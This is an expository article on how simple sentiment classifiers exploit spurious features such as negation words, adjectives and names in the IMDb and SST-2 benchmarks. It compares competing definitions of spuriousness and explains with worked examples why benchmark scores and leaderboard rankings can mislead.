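# How simple models exploit spurious features in sentiment benchmarks, and what this does to scores and rankings

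## Sentiment benchmarks, their leaderboards and the argument at issue

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Film reviews are the standard test material because people write huge numbers of them and usually attach a star rating, which can serve as the correct answer. A program can classify many reviews correctly by adding up the evidence from each word. It labels "A wonderful film with superb acting" positive because "wonderful" and "superb" appear mostly in favourable reviews. But it also labels "Not bad", a mild compliment, negative because "not" and "bad" are both more common in unfavourable reviews. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) uses the phrase "not bad" to illustrate how a model goes wrong once it has learned to associate "not" with negative sentiment.

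Programs of this kind have nonetheless scored close to 90% on the best-known sentiment classification tests. Researchers disagree about what such scores show about a model's ability, and whether rankings based on them put the better models on top.

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model learns from the texts and labels in one part, the training set, then predicts the labels in another, the test set. Many benchmarks also have a development set, on which researchers try out settings before the final test. The usual scoring rule is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of test examples. Every example counts equally, whether its sentiment is obvious or hard to judge. If half the examples are positive, the baseline is 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

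A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their score on a benchmark. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the most influential, for a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks assembled from existing datasets. Entrants run their model on the test texts and upload its predictions to a website, which scores them. The leaderboard ranks models by their average score across all nine tasks, only one of which is sentiment.

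Leaderboards of this sort mostly measure in-distribution performance, where the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In an out-of-distribution test, the test examples come from a different source. Mishra and Arunkumar, for instance, trained ten models on short reviews by critics and tested them on both that kind of review and long reviews by amateurs. The distinction matters because a model can raise its in-distribution score by using any regularity that the training and test sets share, even one that has little to do with opinion.

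### IMDb and SST-2

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDb benchmark, which contains 50,000 labelled user reviews from the Internet Movie Database. Reviews are labelled negative if the reviewer gave a score of 4 or less out of 10, and positive if the score was 7 or more. The benchmark excludes reviews with scores in between. Half the reviews are positive and half are negative, and they are split into a training set and a test set of 25,000 each. The documentation that accompanies the files, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, lists a further 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

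Maas and colleagues were already worried about shortcuts. In an older collection of 2,000 reviews, they found that 1,299 were of films with at least one other review in the collection. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had only positive or only negative ones, so a model could do well by memorising that a certain character's name goes with praise. They therefore capped each film at 30 reviews and put different films in the training and test sets. This stops models from scoring well by memorising cues specific to one film, but they can still exploit spurious cues that recur across films.

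SST-2 comes from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), which started from 10,662 review snippets that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from the Rotten Tomatoes website. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, divided the snippets into 11,855 sentences and the sentences into 215,154 nested phrases. Three paid online workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that one part of a sentence would not influence their rating of the next. SST-2, the two-way version of the task, excludes the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

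GLUE adopted this two-way version as SST-2, with the same development and test sizes but a far larger training set. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the training set's size as 67,349 examples, more than five times the number of sentences in the whole treebank, so it must include phrases too. A model can learn fairly directly from the many short labelled fragments which words are positive and which are negative. The GLUE organisers keep the test labels hidden, whereas the IMDb test labels are public.

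The two datasets differ most obviously in length. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) gives an average of 231 words for IMDb reviews and 21 for the snippets behind SST-2. An IMDb label records the reviewer's own verdict on the film, even where the text wavers, while an SST-2 label records the impression a passage made on other people who saw only that passage. Both datasets lean towards clear cases because they leave out the middle of the scale, which probably excludes many texts that mix positive and negative language.

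### The models

The simplest models use a bag of words, a record of which words a text contains with their order thrown away. Each word has a weight, positive or negative, and the model computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the text and 0 if not, wⱼ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, by comparing how often the word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) choose all the weights together so as to fit the training labels. Either way, "not bad" receives the weight of "not" plus the weight of "bad".

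A simple fix is to count pairs of neighbouring words as features too, which gives "not bad" a weight of its own. In Wang and Manning's experiments, this raised naive Bayes's accuracy on IMDb from 83.55% to 86.59%. But pairs miss a negation when other words separate "not" from the word it reverses. Wang and Manning quote a positive snippet with an example of this, "not an inhumane monster".

Another simple method is to average word vectors. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, learned so that words with similar uses get similar lists, and averages the lists over the text. This helps with rare words but still discards word order.

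Other neural networks take word order into account. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in sequence and updates a running summary. A convolutional network (CNN) applies learned pattern detectors to short stretches of text. Socher and colleagues designed a recursive network that combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences along the grammatical tree, so that "not" can act on the whole phrase it governs.

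Transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa compute a representation of each word from all the other words in the text. Developers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled writing, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. Much of their accuracy comes from the first stage. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on only 500 SST-2 examples, and it scored 88.1% on the test set, higher than the recursive network trained on the full treebank.

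Large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude need no training on the benchmark, because the user describes the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, cites comparisons in which prompted models match or beat fine-tuned ones, though in a study of 26 datasets they trailed smaller fine-tuned models on the more complex tasks. IMDb is still used to test these models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve of them, including GPT-5-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 10,000 IMDb test reviews.

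### Scores from 2012 to 2026

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion* (2025) reports the highest IMDb score in the table below, for a system that combines RoBERTa's output with that of several simpler classifiers. The highest SST-2 score is 97.9%, listed for a model named Z-Code++ on Wizwand's *natural language understanding* page, which compiles published results. The prompted scores come from *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). With a basic prompt, the GPT model scored 91% and the Gemini model 85%. With a few examples, they scored 93% and 91%, and a different prompt raised Gemini's score to 95%. Newer models have appeared since and may score higher.

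| Model | IMDb, % | SST-2, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, single words | 83.6 (2012) | 81.8 (2013) | Wang and Manning; Socher and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, with word pairs | 86.6 (2012) | 83.1 (2013) | Wang and Manning; Socher and colleagues |
| SVM with naive Bayes weights and word pairs | 91.2 (2012) | – | Wang and Manning |
| Averaged word vectors | – | 80.0 (2018) | Wang and colleagues |
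| LSTM, run in both directions | – | 85.9 (2018) | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 95.8 (2019) | 94.9 (2019) | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion*; Nangia and Bowman |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 96.5 (2024) | – | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion* |
| Highest listed score | 97.1 (2025) | 97.9 | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification with Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion*; Wizwand |
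| GPT and Gemini, prompted | – | 85 to 95 (2026) | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* |
| Majority vote of five people | – | 97.8 (2019) | Nangia and Bowman |

The top models have very little room left to improve. At 97.9%, a model gets about 38 of the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences wrong, and the sampling error on a test of that size is around 0.7 points either way. Human results suggest that some of the remaining errors are on sentences whose labels are debatable. Nangia and Bowman gave five crowdworkers 20 practice examples and had them label a random sample of 500 test sentences. Where all five agreed, their answer always matched the official label, so the human score of 97.8% falls short of 100% only because of sentences that people read differently. A model that scores higher may simply be better at predicting how the original three judges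 voted. On IMDb, a BERT entry from 2019 was still among the ten best in June 2025, less than a point behind the leader.

Most of the improvement on IMDb came early. In 2011, the plain bag-of-words classifier that Maas and colleagues used as a baseline scored 87.8%, four fifths of the way from random guessing to the 2025 record.

Small differences in the table are not very reliable, because results for nominally the same model vary considerably between papers. Shanto and Yadav (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, report 93.02% for RoBERTa on IMDb, about 3.5 points below the RoBERTa-large entry. Naive Bayes results vary even more. *A Comparative Analysis of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (2026) reports 61.06% for naive Bayes on IMDb reviews, against 85.18% for logistic regression, and attributes the low score to the method's assumption that words occur independently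 of one another. Wang and Manning's version makes the same assumption but scored 83.55%, so text preparation or model setup in the later paper is a more likely cause.

### The argument in five steps

The case against these scores and rankings runs as follows.

1. The data contain spurious features: properties of the text that predict the label in the dataset but that a model cannot rely on for the intended task.
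2. Simple models learn decision rules based on those features, which are known as shortcuts.
3. Many test examples thereby become easy, since a shortcut is enough to label them correctly.
4. Scores therefore overstate the ability that people take them to show.
5. Rankings can therefore mislead, by placing a model that depends on shortcuts above one that has more of the ability in question.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and even the first is open to challenge. Few people would call the word "superb" a spurious feature, because it predicts a positive label by expressing praise. Whether "not" or the name of an admired director is spurious is less clear, and depends on which of several competing definitions one uses.

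The presence of a spurious feature in the data also does not prove that a particular model uses it. Other features may predict the label better, or a weight on "not bad" may cancel the weights on "not" and "bad". Determining whether a model uses the feature requires evidence about the model as well as the data.

A model may have learned a shortcut that determines its predictions on only a few test examples. An example may also be easy for reasons other than a shortcut. "A wonderful film with superb acting" is easy for both a word counter and a reader who follows every clause, so a high share of easy examples is not in itself a sign of shortcuts.

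Whether a benchmark score overstates a model's ability depends on which ability the score is meant to measure. An accuracy of 88% on IMDb reviews is a fair guide to how well a model will sort more reviews of the same kind. Wang and colleagues wanted GLUE to test "understanding beyond the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs", and a score can overstate that ability by a wide margin. Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences and checked whether a model's prediction flipped from positive to negative. Naive Bayes with word pairs scored 83.1% on the ordinary test, but its prediction flipped for only 19% of the sentences. Their recursive network scored 85.4%, and its prediction flipped for 71%. With only 21 sentences these percentages are rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

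The same result shows how the last step can fail after the fourth has succeeded. The ordinary test score gave little indication of how badly naive Bayes handles negation, but it ranked the two models correctly. A ranking goes wrong only if shortcuts help some models more than others, by enough to outweigh the real difference between them. Mishra and Arunkumar describe such a case, in which one model answers all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, yet ranks above a rival that solves some hard questions but fewer questions in total. They add that which model is better depends on what the user needs. If shortcuts raise every model's score by the same amount, the scores are all too high but the order is unaffected.

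## What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and they occur together by chance or because of a third factor. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more used the word for correlations that fail on new data (126 papers) or are irrelevant to the task (104). Some used it for correlations that could cause harm (80) or that a person doing the task would not use (53).

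A cue can be objectionable on one of these grounds and acceptable on another. For example, a model that labels film reviews might use the word "amazing", the word "not", the name "Spielberg", or a rating the reviewer typed into the text, such as "7/10". "Amazing" expresses an opinion, and "not" can reverse one. "Spielberg" expresses no opinion, but may be more common in favourable reviews if people like his films. "7/10" states the verdict directly. The three best-developed definitions of a spurious feature agree only about "Spielberg".

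### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that meaning comes from the way words combine, so in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. A fluent reader knows that "amazing" can turn up in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task with this property a competency problem. For a task with two equally common labels, the condition is

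p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i

where y is the positive label and xᵢ means that word i occurs in the text. Half of the reviews containing "amazing" should be positive, and so should half of those containing "not" or "Spielberg". Any word that departs from 0.5 is spurious, whatever it means. The simplest models would be helpless on such a task. Naive Bayes, for instance, would give every word a weight of zero and could only guess.

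Real datasets do not meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of how they come to break it. Imagine someone who draws texts from an ideal pool in which the condition holds. Each time they draw a negative text that contains "amazing", they throw it away with probability r and draw again. Half of the "amazing" texts in the pool are positive, and all of these survive. The other half are negative, and only a fraction 1 − r of them survive. The share of positive texts among those containing "amazing" is therefore

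p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection (r = 0), p stays at 0.5. With r = 0.5 it rises to 0.667, and with r = 1 every "amazing" text is positive. Nobody collects data this way, but the rejections represent everything that makes some combinations of word and label rarer than others, from crowdworkers' instructions to ordinary habits of speech.

Collecting more data by the same method leaves the bias in place and makes it easier to detect. The authors use a z-test, which compares the observed share of positive texts, p̂, with the variation that chance would produce:

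z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. Suppose r = 0.5 and the word occurs 900 times, 600 of them in positive texts. Then z = 0.167 / 0.0167 = 10, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If the word occurs only 9 times, 6 of them in positive texts, the proportion is the same but z is 1. A fair coin would give at least 6 heads in 9 flips about a quarter of the time, so detecting a bias of this size takes a larger dataset.

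Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a threshold equivalent to a z of about 5 when they tested the 28,000 different words in the SNLI dataset. In a two-way task, a word that occurs fewer than 25 times cannot reach 5 even if every occurrence has the same label, so the test will miss rare cues such as the names of obscure directors. *ToMATO* (2025), which presents a benchmark on inferring characters' mental states, uses a lower threshold of 1.96 and reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 6.04% for a rival benchmark. About 5% of common, unbiased words would pass that threshold by chance, so percentages of this size are weak evidence of bias.

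On IMDb, "amazing" fails the test by a wide margin. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that 83% of the reviews containing "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" in a sample of the training data were positive. In the rejection model, that corresponds to an r of about 0.8, as if someone had discarded four in five of the negative reviews with these words. If the same rates hold across all 25,000 training reviews, about 1,080 reviews contain one of the three words, and z is about 22.

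Gardner and colleagues accept that a review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive, and that a system should exploit this if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They call the word "a red herring" when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. So the definition applies only to some uses of a benchmark. A company that sorts customer reviews needs only accurate classification, while the designers of GLUE included SST-2 as a test of understanding.

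### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the competency condition treats very different words alike. Suppose that in the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a favourable review because the reviewers like pizza. It is easy to imagine people who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine people who use "amazing" to express displeasure. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

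The formal name for the property that "pizza" has here is counterfactual invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it for a model f and some property Z of the text that ought not to matter. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Eisenstein asks the same question about the true label. A feature poses a real threat, on this view, if it is informative about the label although changing it would leave the label as it was. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had already sorted words by a similar question: how likely is the label to change if another word takes this one's place?

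Eisenstein illustrates the idea with an invented language of restaurant reviews. Each review names a dish and judges it, and a number α controls how strongly the dish and the judgement are correlated. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then out of 100 reviews 40 praise pizza, 40 criticise sushi, 10 criticise pizza and 10 praise sushi. A model that looks only at the dish can get 80 of them right, even though swapping the dishes would not change the sentiment of any review. The dish predicts the sentiment only because of the diners' tastes, a third factor that statisticians call a confounder. In a town where people prefer sushi and α is −0.6, the same model would get only 20 out of 100 reviews right.

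"Spielberg" is a spurious feature in the same way as "pizza". His name may appear more often in positive reviews because people like his films, but changing the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the sentence positive. IMDb's training and test sets share no films, but this does not remove the cue, because different films by the same director can appear in both sets.

"Amazing" is safer, since a model that has learned what it usually means is unlikely to go badly wrong unless the meaning changes. The word would still be less reliable on a website where people were more often sarcastic, even if its dictionary meaning stayed the same.

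The same invented language shows why almost no word is completely uninformative. If α is 0, the dish gives no information about the sentiment. Reviewers can praise a dish directly ("was delicious") or by negation ("wasn't disappointing"), and can criticise it directly ("was disappointing") or by negation ("wasn't delicious"). If they speak directly 90% of the time in both cases, "wasn't" is equally common in praise and criticism, so by itself it gives a model no information. But 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are favourable.

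One could make "delicious" uninformative by having people criticise a dish with "wasn't delicious" 90% of the time. But "wasn't" would then appear in 90% of the criticism and only 10% of the praise, so it would predict the label. Both words are uninformative only if people use negation exactly half the time, for praise and criticism alike. Eisenstein writes this condition as α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = ½, where β₊ and β₋ are the shares of praise and criticism that people express directly. People don't talk this way, and a more realistic grammar would add many similar conditions. So if the probability of a positive label given a word differs from 0.5, that doesn't show that anything went wrong when the dataset was built.

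A word can also be perfectly balanced across labels and still matter to the sentiment. In the half-and-half language, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. The competency condition concerns frequencies we can count, while counterfactual invariance concerns what would happen if the text were different, and neither implies the other.

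A drawback of the second approach is that someone has to decide what the label would have been. This is fairly simple for SST-2, because new raters could label the edited passage. But an IMDb label is the reviewer's own score, which no later edit to the text can change. If the approach is taken literally, the label is therefore invariant to every word in the review. For such cases, Eisenstein reverses the question and asks whether the text would have been different if the reviewer's opinion had been different. With a lower opinion of the film, the reviewer would probably not have written "amazing" or "7/10", but would still have mentioned Spielberg.

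Researchers who define spurious features by causation can still disagree about whether a particular word is spurious. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) gives "amazing" as an example of a spurious feature, on the grounds that it correlates with positive sentiment but does not cause it. Eisenstein treats such adjectives as direct causes of the sentiment. Both positions make sense, because "cause" can mean that a word guarantees the label or only that it influences the label.

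### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give each of these two meanings its own measure. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if some other word replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with a different label, and without the feature, would gain the label if one put the feature in. In symbols:

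PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

xᵢ is the feature, x₋ᵢ is the rest of the text and y is the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the text would have with the feature in place, and Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label it would have with something else in the feature's place. Both measures describe one feature in one context, and they can be averaged over contexts to give an overall figure for the feature.

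Suppose we replace "not" with another word that fits in 100 negative one-line reviews. If readers now judge 80 of them positive, "not" has a PN of 0.8 for the negative label. Suppose we then insert "not" at random into 100 positive reviews that lack it. If 30 become negative, its PS is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but Joshi and colleagues estimated the PN of negation in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model replace the negation words in 20 examples and relabelled the results themselves. Their estimate was 0.8, which is rough because the sample was so small.

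Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. Since context can override almost any word, nearly every word is spurious to some degree, as Gardner and colleagues hold. Joshi and colleagues then divide spurious features into two kinds by their probability of necessity (PN). An irrelevant feature, such as "Spielberg" in their sentiment example, has low PN and low PS, and a good model should ignore it. A necessary feature, such as "not", has high PN but low PS. A model needs "not" to interpret "not bad", but the word alone does not determine the sentiment. Using "not" is a mistake only if the model ignores the words around it.

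Irrelevant and necessary features have to be tested differently. A researcher can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. That does not work for "not", because changing it should change the prediction. The researcher has to keep "not" and alter the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties that may cause errors of their own. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with a related NLI cue, the share of words that two sentences have in common. They tested one RoBERTa model on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences shared most of their words but the second did not follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on one set and 93.6% on the other. Necessary features are also harder to remove. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap from a model's internal representations, its accuracy fell sharply, whereas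 erasing an irrelevant punctuation cue did little damage.

The measures work less well for long texts. An IMDb review that contains "amazing" will usually express approval in several other ways. Replacing the word would rarely change the review's overall sentiment, so its PN would be low, and on a strict reading it would count as irrelevant, along with "Spielberg". The same is true of a single "not". Necessity works better for SST-2, where the sentences are short and one word can decide the sentiment.

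### The limits of balancing

If every informative word is spurious, one remedy is to balance the dataset by adding, removing or reweighting examples until no word favours either label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot fully succeed. Their example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. But a model can memorise the pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then label the test phrase "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

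One could also balance pairs of words, so that "not good" appeared equally often in positive and negative texts. The examples would then contain no evidence that "not" reverses "good", so no model could learn this from them. If one balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the labels would be unrelated to the texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

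Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People rely on defaults when they lack context. For example, they assume that someone who received a gift was pleased, and revise the assumption if they learn more. A model that had never learned that "amazing" is usually praise would lack part of what English speakers know. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer to add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and to let models decline to answer when a text is unclear. They agree, however, that a model should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

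Later experiments support their point about pairs. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted the SNLI training examples to reduce the bias of 3,866 words at once. The average gap between a word's label frequencies and an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but a similar measure of bias for a sample of 200 word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. They then trained RoBERTa on the reweighted data and tested it on examples containing the most biased words. It was still more accurate when an example had the word's usual label, both on SNLI and on a dataset of duplicate questions.

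Dodge and Smith also co-wrote *Competency Problems*, but the later paper makes a narrower claim. It applies the rule against informative words only to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where it treats the rule as relatively uncontroversial. In SNLI, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label, although the word's presence has no bearing on how two sentences relate. The rule is harder to defend for sentiment, because "amazing" is evidence of whether a reviewer liked a film.

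Editing examples by hand has limits too. Gardner and colleagues found as much single-word bias in minimally rewritten IMDb reviews, which Gardner and a larger team had produced for a 2020 paper, as in the originals. Every rewrite had reversed the label. If an editor makes a favourable review hostile by changing "amazing" to "awful", both words still appear with their usual labels. Their analysis suggests that edits remove the bias only if changing each word reverses the label about half the time, but it assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic.

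### Correlations in the data and their use by a model

All three definitions concern texts and labels, so they can establish that a feature is spurious but not that a particular model uses it. A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned, and two models can learn different rules from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava demonstrated this with MNLI, another NLI dataset. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, kept ten that predicted a label, and edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. If a model's confidence in the associated label dropped reliably, they concluded that the model had used the pattern. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing any one of three patterns associated with contradiction shifted BERT's confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's.

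A pattern that predicts the label well may therefore have little influence on a given model. However, a failed test does not always mean that the model ignores the pattern. The MNLI pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label did not pass the test for either model, yet removing it moved the prediction by 7.4 points on average. The pattern was rare, so there may have been too few examples to be sure.

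For sentiment, the result depends on what counts as removing a word. Ravuru and Srivastava could test eight groups of opinion words on IMDb, and by their test BERT used none of them. But their edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an editor who removed "amazing" would have to keep the praise, for instance by substituting another favourable word. The result therefore suggests only that BERT does not depend on that exact word. BERT could still rely on words of praise in general, as a model must to classify film reviews well.

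### The four cues compared

The table applies each definition to the four cues. Gardner and colleagues discuss "amazing", and Joshi and colleagues discuss "Spielberg" and negation. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions, not measurements.

| Cue | Competency problems | Counterfactual invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | Spurious, because it predicts the label | Not spurious: changing it can change the sentiment | Partly spurious: it can decide a short text, but context can override it |
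| "not" | Spurious if it is more common with one label | Not spurious: removing it can reverse the sentiment | Spurious but necessary, at least in short texts |
| "Spielberg" | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious if it predicts the label, because another name would leave the sentiment alone | Spurious and irrelevant |
| "7/10" | Spurious, because it almost gives the label away | Not spurious: a different verdict would bring a different rating | Barely spurious, because it is almost sufficient |

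The rating is the hardest cue to classify as spurious or genuine. It is the most reliable of the four, since IMDb labels come from the reviewer's own score and a score typed into the text will nearly always match it. It misleads only in unusual sentences, such as "the first film was a 7/10, but this one is a 3". A human reader would readily use the rating, but a program that searched for a number followed by "/10" could label reviews containing one without reading anything else.

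People object to the rating because it lets a model skip the reading that the benchmark was supposed to require. Counterfactual invariance and sufficiency do not capture this objection, because they measure how a cue relates to the label, not how much reading a model has to do. The competency condition rules out the rating, but it rules out "amazing" as well. It is probably best to judge the rating by the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to recover the reviewer's verdict, the rating is excellent evidence. If it is to test the understanding of prose, the designers should delete ratings from the texts, which is easy to do. The same remedy would not work for words like "amazing", because deleting every word that expresses an opinion would destroy the task.

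The same choice of purpose determines whether "amazing" is a spurious feature when a word-count model uses it to label a review positive. Gardner and colleagues consider it spurious if the benchmark is supposed to test language understanding. Eisenstein considers it legitimate evidence because the word helps to determine the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues would allow a model to use the word but not to treat it as sufficient. A word-count model comes close to treating it as sufficient, because it adds the same amount to the score for "amazing" in "an amazing film" and in "far from amazing", and relies on other words to offset the error.

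The last two positions are more convincing for sentiment, because the task is to detect praise. They also weaken the first step of the case against these benchmarks. If simple models owe their scores mostly to words like "amazing", the problem is more that the data contain too few reviews in which such words mislead than that they contain spurious features. In the IMDb sample, a rule based only on "amazing" and the other two words would have correctly classified 83% of the reviews that contained them. To show that a model relies on spurious features in a stronger sense, a critic would have to show that cues like "Spielberg" affect its predictions.

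## How a simple model learns a shortcut

Naive Bayes is simple enough to train by hand, because training only involves counting the reviews in each class that contain each word. In an invented training set of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, "bad" occurs in 100 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones, while "not" occurs in 300 and 450, respectively.

To classify a new review, the model starts from the odds of the two labels, here 1 to 1, and multiplies them by a ratio for each word that the review contains. The ratio is the share of positive reviews with the word divided by the share of negative reviews with it. (Some versions also treat absent words as evidence, but this one counts only words that are present.)

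"bad": 0.10 / 0.40 = 1/4

"not": 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3

"not bad": 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 give a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, that the review is positive. "Bad" alone would give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. Adding "not" therefore makes the model more confident that the review is negative, although a reader would take "not bad" as mild praise.

The model makes this mistake because it combines the evidence word by word. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so "not" has a single weight, here −0.41, which the model adds to the score of every review that contains the word. To handle negation, the weight would have to be positive in "not bad" and negative in "not good". More data would not help, because the counts are accurate and "not" really is more common in the negative reviews.

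No other choice of weights solves the problem. A model would have to label "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. The weight of "not" would then have to be negative, to lower the score of "good" from above zero to below it, and also positive, to raise the score of "bad" from below zero to above it. Logistic regression and the SVM therefore also fail when their features are single words. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive or (XOR), because a phrase is negative if it has a bad word or a negation, but not if it has both.

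Adding a feature for the pair "not bad" can help, but naive Bayes makes poor use of it. If the pair occurs in 30 positive and 10 negative reviews, its ratio is 3. The model still multiplies this by the ratios for "not" and "bad", whose product is 1/6. The result is 1/6 × 3 = 1/2, or a 33% chance that the review is positive. The pair would need a ratio above 6 for the model to predict positive. Logistic regression sets all the weights together, so it can give the pair as much weight as it needs to fit the training data.

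Neither model learns what "not" does in general. A weight for "not bad" doesn't help with "not dreadful", which may never occur in the training set. This is probably one reason naive Bayes with word pairs did so badly when Socher and colleagues negated positive sentences.

Counting also does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that appear alongside it. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, a logistic regression trained on film-review sentences gave the surname of the actor Steven Seagal a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

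### Why the model still scores well

A rule can be wrong about language and right about most reviews. Suppose a cue occurs in a share c of the reviews and points to the correct label with probability p, and the model labels a share q of the remaining reviews correctly. Then

accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × q

For illustration, suppose the cue appears in 60% of reviews and points to the correct label in 85% of those. If the model follows the cue whenever it appears and classifies 60% of the other reviews correctly, its accuracy is 0.51 + 0.24 = 75%. If the cue is right only half the time in new data, and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 0.30 + 0.24 = 54%, barely better than guessing. An in-distribution test would not reveal this drop.

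How far accuracy falls depends on how common the cue is. If an actor's name appeared in 1% of reviews and went from predicting the correct label 85% of the time to always predicting the wrong one, overall accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point.

Longer reviews are easier for the model to classify because they usually contain several cues. If a review has three cues, each right 85% of the time and independent of the others, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. Cues in real reviews overlap, so the gain is smaller, but the other words in a long review can often outweigh a misread "not bad".

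### Why more capable models take shortcuts too

A bag-of-words model can only score a text by adding up its words, but an LSTM or a transformer can represent negation, so its shortcuts need a different explanation.

Simple models learn shortcuts partly because several rules often fit the training data equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned to use position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training data, since the moons were smaller. Shape would have worked equally well, but nothing in the data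 indicated that it was the intended rule.

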